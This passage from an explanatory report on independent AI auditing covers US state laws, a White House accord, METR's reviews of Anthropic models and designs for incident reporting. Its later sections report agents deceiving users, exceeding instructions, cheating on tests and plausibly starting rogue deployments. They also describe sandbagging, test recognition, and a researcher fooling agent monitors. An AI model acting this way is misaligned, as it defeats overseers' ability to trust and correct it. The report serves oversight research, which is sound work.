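| California AB 1405 | No | The same agency registers auditors and can remove them | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer, applying tests in the law | Duty begins on 1 January 2028 |
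| White House accord | Yes, but the promise is voluntary | The developer | Auditor to be in place by 31 December 2026 |

### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, as reproduced by the legislative tracking service GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can become a designated IVO.

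The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify sound methods for assessing them, and whether its staff have enough technical skill. The applicant must also manage its conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. It may charge that company a reasonable market rate but may not accept payment that depends on its findings. Applicants must submit the tests and methods they propose to use, so the agency can judge these as well as their credentials.

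The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misstatements in an application, an audit report or a required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate records;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

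Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, any changes to the information in its application, and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains why. The law does not require it to report how many companies it examined or how many fell short, so legislators will not be able to tell from the reports whether its verdicts have become suspiciously lenient.

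The greatest limitation is a clause stating that nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. This also weakens the threat of suspension. An auditor that loses its designation loses only the extra business the designation brought, which may be little if no customer, insurer or other government asks for a designated auditor.

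An earlier, more ambitious draft of the bill, as it stood in July 2026, would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond it. Designated IVOs would have applied the higher set. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not master every field in which companies use AI, from health care to critical infrastructure. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The working groups draw on more expertise, but the state will now certify examiners without having decided what a safe system must achieve.

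### The auditor registry in AB 1405

AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813, applies to more auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first join a state registry, according to the law's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A group that only measures how well a model can hack would probably fall outside that definition.

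Registered auditors must show their registration number in their advertising and give each client a signed report. They may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants can be exempt from some reporting and independence rules because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them.

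Legislators weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients. Earlier versions made an auditor wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client, and barred an auditor from examining a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job a few days later. Because developers often recruit evaluators, this gap may matter more than the ban on result-dependent fees, as a future salary can be worth more than a share of one audit's price. The general rule on conflicts of interest might cover an obvious bargain, but the bargain would be hard to prove.

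Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

The history of California's bills explains why the state began with the auditors. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several other bills that lost similar clauses. Four business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures and no way to discipline bad auditors. The committee concluded that this gap had held back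 audit mandates more than any lack of interest. The groups stood to gain from avoiding audits, but they were right about the gap. If California's agency fills it, that argument against a mandate will be much weaker.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It did so without waiting for a licensing system for auditors. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these conditions, whichever is later. A developer that fails to arrange an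 audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Its report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and be signed by the lead auditor. These rules make it easier to trace a careless or compromised audit to particular people, which partly addresses the problem that Andersen exposed.

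However, the law creates no body to approve auditors or inspect their work. Its civil penalties fall on developers, so an auditor that falsely cleared a developer would instead risk its reputation, its contract and liability under general fraud law. The state will also find it hard to catch a false report. The developer sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and if they ask for access to the report itself, the developer may still redact material such as trade secrets. An official rechecking the auditor's reasoning might therefore not see the evidence behind it.

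Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI has few standards that everyone accepts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, warns that few candidates may qualify at first. Financial auditors may not understand frontier models, and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. A shortage has one benefit, because an auditor with other clients waiting depends less on each one. But it also makes a bad auditor hard to punish, because barring it could leave a developer unable to comply with the law.

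California could supply what Illinois lacks, but perhaps not in time. The Illinois duty begins on the day California's agency must finish its criteria for IVOs, and California's registry may not open until a year later. Developers may therefore choose their first Illinois auditors before anyone holds a California designation.

Some mandates outside the United States are older or broader. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits, and Vietnam's AI law requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. Under the EU law, as in Illinois, platforms pay for their own audits. Unlike Illinois, the EU bars an auditor from selling related services to the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit and requires it to step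 down after ten consecutive years.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control set out in the two-page document. First, the developer monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

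The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December 2026, and on 3 December the companies agreed dates for the other steps. Each would also form its internal team and announce a plan for the technical controls by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims for its independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

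On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check it against. This order may make sense if the auditor helps to identify gaps, but an auditor that helps to design the controls will later have to judge its own advice. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, independent directors choose a listed company's financial auditor, but the accord asks them to oversee the results. By the time the board committee meets, managers may already have signed the auditor's contract.

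Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she argues that two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to build its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that customers mistook a limited finding for a general endorsement. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

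Both writers make their living from audits, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells the services she discusses. Established firms gain when a government sets entry requirements that they already meet, particularly if the rules exclude cheaper competitors or research groups without formal accreditation. The writers' objection is still correct, since the accord lets the companies decide who counts as independent. Their commercial interest is a better reason to examine the solutions they favour than to dismiss the objection. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of auditors' work. Independent review would raise p, and disclosure would help readers discount a doubtful report. But a firm could meet all these conditions and still lose next year's contract for an honest report. The Gujarat trial took the choice of auditor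 away from the client, and auditors who depend on clients' fees have little reason to ask for the same change.

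## What evaluators examine and how much their results can show

Even a financially independent evaluator can judge only what the developer lets it see. In spring 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish it.

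### One engagement from start to finish

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR carried out a narrow review. METR examined the claim about automated R&D for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic read the review before publication and remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed anything. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared.

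Work began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with further evidence. The document included an internal review of the risk report and the questions from a staff survey. The team could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. METR also used its earlier measurements of how well Claude models complete long software tasks.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The survey was the weak point because the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

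Five of the 16 employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted the five individually, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR could not have found this mistake by testing the model.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. In one version, METR assessed the risk report as it stood. In the other, it took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer. Anthropic made no redactions. METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended that readers use the original.

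Publishing both versions matters because a developer can improve its report while the evaluator is still writing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. That is good for safety, but readers who see only the final version may think the developer's first attempt was better than it was.

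Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review published in October. Anthropic still had a right of veto over the review, but again made no redactions.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published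 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The assessment's best-known estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and that METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's staff saw far more than they had in the spring, but readers had to take more of the argument on trust.

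METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, shows why the extra access was worth having. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Confirming, challenging or helping the developer

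The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions that outside assessors can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. METR's spring review was mostly confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can do this by rerunning the developer's tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.

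These checks catch different errors. Rerunning a test can reveal a programming mistake or show that the result changes when a question is reworded. It cannot show that a biology quiz is a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon. An expert has to review the test's design to find that problem, but would not notice a fault in the software that ran the test. Exact replication is also hard because the assessor needs full instructions and a nearly identical version of the model, and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

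Outsiders assess robustness with their own methods, such as attacking a model's safeguards in ways the developer had not tried. In supplementation, the developer brings in outsiders because it lacks staff or specialist knowledge. This can make a model safer, but the Forum acknowledges that it is less about evaluating the developer's safety claims. A developer that announces "third-party testing" may mean any of the three, so customers should ask which one it commissioned.

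### From the model to the company

Evaluators at first mainly tested capabilities, meaning what a model can do. A capability test is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because someone else may get better results from the same model. When Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, METR replied that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as generating 1,000 attempts and choosing the answer by vote. METR thought this too costly to create a serious sabotage risk, but cheaper computing could change that judgement.

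Safeguards need separate tests. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. Evaluators can test a version of the model without safeguards to see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed, then test whether they hold.

One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes. AI agents usually have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. That conclusion depends on the developer actually monitoring the written reasoning, and on that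 writing reflecting the agents' actual reasoning.

Evaluators who study behaviour examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A model that can break into a computer may never try, or may try whenever a task becomes difficult. Behaviour is harder to test than capability because it depends on the situation, and on what the model appears to treat as its situation.

The broadest subject evaluators examine is the developer's own practices, including who can approve a release, how the company protects its models from theft, and what its staff do after a worrying result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. For example, a developer may guard its public product well but protect its training computers badly, or let its staff use a more capable model with wider permissions.

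Customers cannot scrutinize a model that a company uses only internally. An evaluator has to learn that the model exists, obtain access to it and find out what employees let it do.

### What access lets an evaluator conclude

Hurel and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and see the answers. This is enough to prove that a model can produce a dangerous answer, but it reveals little about why, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the developer uses a riskier version elsewhere.

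Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. It may include logits, the scores used to choose the model's next word, or activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. These can help an evaluator investigate whether a model that scored poorly lacks the ability being tested or is performing below its ability.

White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its design, training data and development records. An evaluator with the weights can study all of the model's internal workings or retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. To find out whether managers overruled a warning, the evaluator also needs decision records and interviews with staff, who may explain how the company's written rules work in practice.

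Developers have good reasons to be careful with such access. Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. They identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
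- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The study rates the severity of each of these risks for six kinds of access, from sending the model simple queries to accessing the computers that run it. It then recommends technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assigns responsibility for them to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, it recommends giving an evaluator only the access a particular test requires, and only for a limited time.

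This approach makes a blanket refusal harder to justify, because a developer would have to explain which risk it fears and why the matching protection is inadequate. But workshop participants, including people from frontier developers, based the severity ratings on their own judgement, and the ratings do not measure how often evaluators have caused a leak. The theft of METR's account key in 2026 shows that at least one of the seven risks is real.

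Evaluators need protection from developers too. Brundage and colleagues propose secure testing environments in which the evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot watch the tests, influence them or train its next model on the questions. The UK institute and Anthropic have tried software for such tests, but by early 2026 they had used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

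### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors may reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The level does not measure safety, since an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
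|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of one system; some private documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
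| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, in full; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

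In practice, AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ most in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts the developer's account of its practices, while at AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, checks that the model being examined is the one customers use, and compares written rules with records of actual decisions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for people who think the company might cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that countries may one day need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

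They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Practice in December 2025 fell well short of this. Developers gave most evaluators little access and often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used.

The paper counts METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of the paper's many contributors worked at METR. By November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic had some features of an AAL-2 audit, including its length, interviews and use of internal data on computing power. But it addressed only the speed of AI research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would look at company practices more broadly.

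Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the debate over auditing has moved faster than the science. She argues that companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could plainly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. An auditor could therefore meet every access requirement for AAL-2 and still have to rely on judgement for the most important conclusion.

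### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers February and March 2026 and tries to assess companies rather than individual products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR calls the report the first cross-industry assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend.

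METR's researchers asked what the companies' agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. They used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own systems. They also studied how the companies used and monitored their agents.

METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to succeed or appear to succeed. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

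METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so these limits may not have held for long.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against a user's intentions. METR found 18 during its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and participating companies shared two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

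The count does not show how many cases occurred or how often. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, chose the 18 it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' tests and behaviour. This probably reflects how much Anthropic disclosed and does not show that its agents behave worse than its rivals'.

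METR sorted the incidents into four severity tiers and used Claude Opus 4.7 to score them within each tier. Seven come from that model's own system card, so a human check of those scores would be worthwhile. The catalogue is strong evidence that such behaviour occurs at more than one company, but METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept private.

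### What a clean test proves

If evaluators run a model 1,000 times and see no failures, the true failure rate may still be high enough to matter once millions of people use the model.

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p. It passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this equal to 0.05:

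(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, evaluators can put an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, because a model with a true rate that high or higher would produce such a run no more than 5% of the time. This bound doesn't estimate how often the model fails. To lower it to one failure in 10 million uses, evaluators would need 30 million trials without a failure.

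A 0.3% failure rate may be tolerable when the failure is a rude answer, but not when it is help with a biological weapon. No evaluator can run enough trials to rule out a very rare failure, so developers also argue that the failure rate matters less if a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. This argument can support a stronger conclusion than a count of clean trials, but only as long as the model still lacks that knowledge.

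### Why real tests show less

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If evaluators write 50 scenarios and run each one 20 times, they have 1,000 results but perhaps not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. If the model always responds to a given scenario in the same way, they have only 50, and the upper bound is 3/50, or 6%.

It also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real requests involve an unusual combination of software tools that the evaluators never tried, and the model fails on half of them. Those failures affect 0.5% of all requests, or 50,000 in 10 million. No number of additional trials of the same kind would reveal the problem.

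Attackers widen the gap because, rather than choosing requests at random, they look for one that works and can then reuse it. A product can also change after a test, even if the model does not, when the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

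High scores can also mislead. A model may have seen the questions in training, or it may cheat, as METR's agents did in more than 100 solutions. Cotra raises a similar doubt about alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model follows its developer's intentions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved a model's conduct or taught it to do well on the tests.

As models improve, evaluators also run out of tests that are hard enough. Anthropic, for example, relied on a survey of 16 employees as a result. By November 2026, METR was reporting in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

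### When a model recognises a test

A model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario, and behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as a driver slows down on spotting a speed camera. The test results may then show little about how the model usually behaves.

If a model recognises 90% of its trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The 3/n upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 3%, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognised every test, evaluators would learn nothing from the clean results about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

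Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but replied that the argument did not cover simple thoughts. A model might notice that a situation looks like a test without writing any reasoning, even if it would need many written steps to plan sabotage. METR considered it unlikely that Opus 4 was hiding significant misaligned reasoning, partly because earlier models had given no cause for alarm and partly because its abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

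A model that recognizes it is being tested could also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic doubted that this would serve a misaligned model's purposes, since people give less work and fewer permissions to a model that seems unreliable. METR disagreed because a misaligned model might benefit from hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came. If sandbagging could serve a model's purposes, a low score is weaker evidence of safety, whether or not Opus 4 was sandbagging.

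When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to search the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It also sent OpenAI questions to check whether the results might be misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence, but they came from the company whose model was being tested.

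The Frontier Risk Report has a similar weakness. METR's view that companies can usefully monitor their agents' reasoning rests partly on the companies' statements that they did not intentionally train that reasoning to look legible. An auditor with access to training records could check those statements, which black-box access alone would not allow.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying what models do in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. METR's Frontier Risk Report put little weight on standard tests of behaviour or staged demonstrations of misalignment, and gave more attention to incidents. METR believes most public examples of these incidents came from real use. To study ordinary work routinely, an evaluator would need the developer's internal logs, and the developer would have to record each time an agent did something it should not have.

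## What a shared incident record contains

Only people with access to a developer's internal logs can learn from them, so somebody has to write up a failure in a form that regulators, customers and rival developers can find and compare with similar failures. The choice of fields matters because nobody can later count what the records left out. If records omit a model's version, for example, readers cannot tell whether an update fixed a fault or introduced it.

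### Four designs

The OECD wrote its reporting framework for use across countries and industries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible fields from four existing sources to 29. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

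Under the OECD's framework, a report can meet the standard without giving the date, the country, the system's name or the companies involved. These fields are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and an injured patient may not know whose model a hospital uses. Authorities can make more fields compulsory, and those that take reports from developers should do so, because a developer knows which version of its own model was running.

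The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed a more demanding list. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) compared 12 databases and documents on AI harm with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. They found that the older industries kept better records of near misses and of the safeguards in place when something went wrong, and they included both in their list.

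The AI Incident Database separates an incident from the reports about it, so one entry can gather many news articles on the same event. It also has "variants", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam define as further cases in which the same system causes similar harm for the same reasons. Editors can attach variants to the original incident instead of treating each one as a new discovery.

The fourth design comes from India. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposed 30 fields for any industry, with categories of severity and cause for telecoms and energy networks. Agarwal works at the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which later wrote a national standard on the same subject. The Government of India (2026) formally notified the standard in April 2026.

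The table compares the four designs. Its entries for the AI Incident Database cover the core fields that Agarwal and Nene listed in September 2024.

| Field | Question it answers | OECD form | CSET list | AI Incident Database | Indian schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and dates | Is this event new, and how long did it last? | Title required; first date optional | Start and end dates | ID, title, one date | ID, title, one date |
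| System and version | Which product failed, and who else uses it? | Optional | In technical documents | No core field | Name and version |
| Developer and deployer | Who can fix it? | Optional, in one field | Separate | Separate, marked "alleged" | Separate |
| Context of use | Where else might it happen? | Optional | Purpose and sector | Only in added classifications | Purpose and sector |
| What happened | What did the system do? | Required | Incident or near miss | Description | Summary of up to 250 words |
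| Harm | Who suffered, and how badly? | Type and severity required; numbers optional | Type, people affected, seven severity factors | Alleged harmed parties | Affected parties, eight types of harm, four severity levels |
| Suspected cause | Why might it have happened? | Required, in six categories | Technical and other factors | Only in added classifications | Four categories |
| Safeguards | What failed, and what held? | None | Included | None | None |
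| Response | What did the company do? | Optional | Included | No core field | None |
| Evidence | Can a reader check the account? | Supporting material required | System and data documents | Linked reports | Link to an article or description |
| Similar events | Has it happened before? | None | None | Variants | None |

### Dates, systems and events

A reader can use an incident's start, detection and end dates to work out how long a fault lasted and how long it went unnoticed. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents includes all three dates, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not define them. For the end date, one company might enter the day it repaired the system, while another might enter the day the harm stopped. Their template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal. Reporters using the template also mark each date as known, estimated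 or unknown.

A useful record also includes who noticed the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A registry that recorded this for every event could show whether developers' monitoring was improving.

An incident record needs separate fields for the developer and the deployer. A deployer is the organisation that uses a system, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. If the hospital set up a working tool badly, other hospitals need a warning about the settings, but if the tool itself was faulty, every customer needs a repair. The OECD's form puts developers and deployers in one field, so a reader may not know which to approach.

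Under the template by Sidhu and colleagues, reporters use the description to record what the system visibly did and leave causes for later. This is a good rule because a reporter who has a theory may omit details that do not fit it. Even basic facts can be hard to establish from press coverage. In an early classification on the AI Incident Database's website, coders marked 41 events as harmful and 15 as near misses, but could not tell which label applied to another 44.

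### Disagreement over severity

The OECD's form has five severity levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses a different scale, which mostly concerns physical harm and includes hazard, injury and death.

Dixon and Frase keep the two questions apart. Their list first records whether harm occurred, then describes it by seven factors:

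- whether anyone can put the harm right;
- how acutely it affected people;
- whether it fell more heavily on some groups than on others;
- how many people it affected;
- how long it lasted;
- whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out;
- how often they suffered the harm.

They leave combining these factors into a single score to later work. Agarwal and Nene do offer a ranking from low to critical, but they illustrate every level with outages and poor service, from a brief slowdown (low) to a nationwide failure (critical).

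These approaches differ widely in how they treat one of Dixon and Frase's examples, in which the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that disproportionately misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters. Agarwal and Nene's examples offer no guidance because no service went down. The OECD monitor's scale also fits poorly because the main harm was not physical. On the OECD's form, the case is at least an "incident", but the reporter has to decide whether it was a serious one. CSET's factors would highlight the unequal treatment and the shoppers' lack of choice.

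A single label can also hide differences that matter to a regulator. A faulty system that costs 10,000 people $20 each causes the same total loss as one that costs a single person $200,000. The first case may call for automatic refunds and the second for urgent help to someone who has lost a home. A registry should therefore keep the underlying facts, such as the number of victims and the size of each loss, even if it also publishes a label like "serious". Anyone can then apply a new scale to those facts, which they couldn't recover from the label alone.

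### Disagreement over cause

The OECD's form divides the AI system's connection to an incident into six categories. Three are direct: the system was the main cause, contributed, or failed to act when it should have. The other three are indirect: human error, failure to comply with the law, and a category that combines overreliance with intentional misuse. Overreliance and misuse are a poor combination because they call for different responses. A count of this category alone would not show how many incidents call for training, as when a doctor accepts a diagnostic tool's bad advice, and how many call for stopping someone, as when a person uses facial recognition to spy on others.

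Dixon and Frase record technical factors separately from other factors, partly to distinguish deliberate harm from accidents. The separation does not quite do this, because they count data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, as a technical factor. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, divides its six mechanisms into intentional and unintentional. Agarwal and Nene's four categories are misconfiguration, errors in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, security weaknesses and human error. These categories suit a telecoms network, but a chatbot that learned to flatter its users would not fit easily into any of them.

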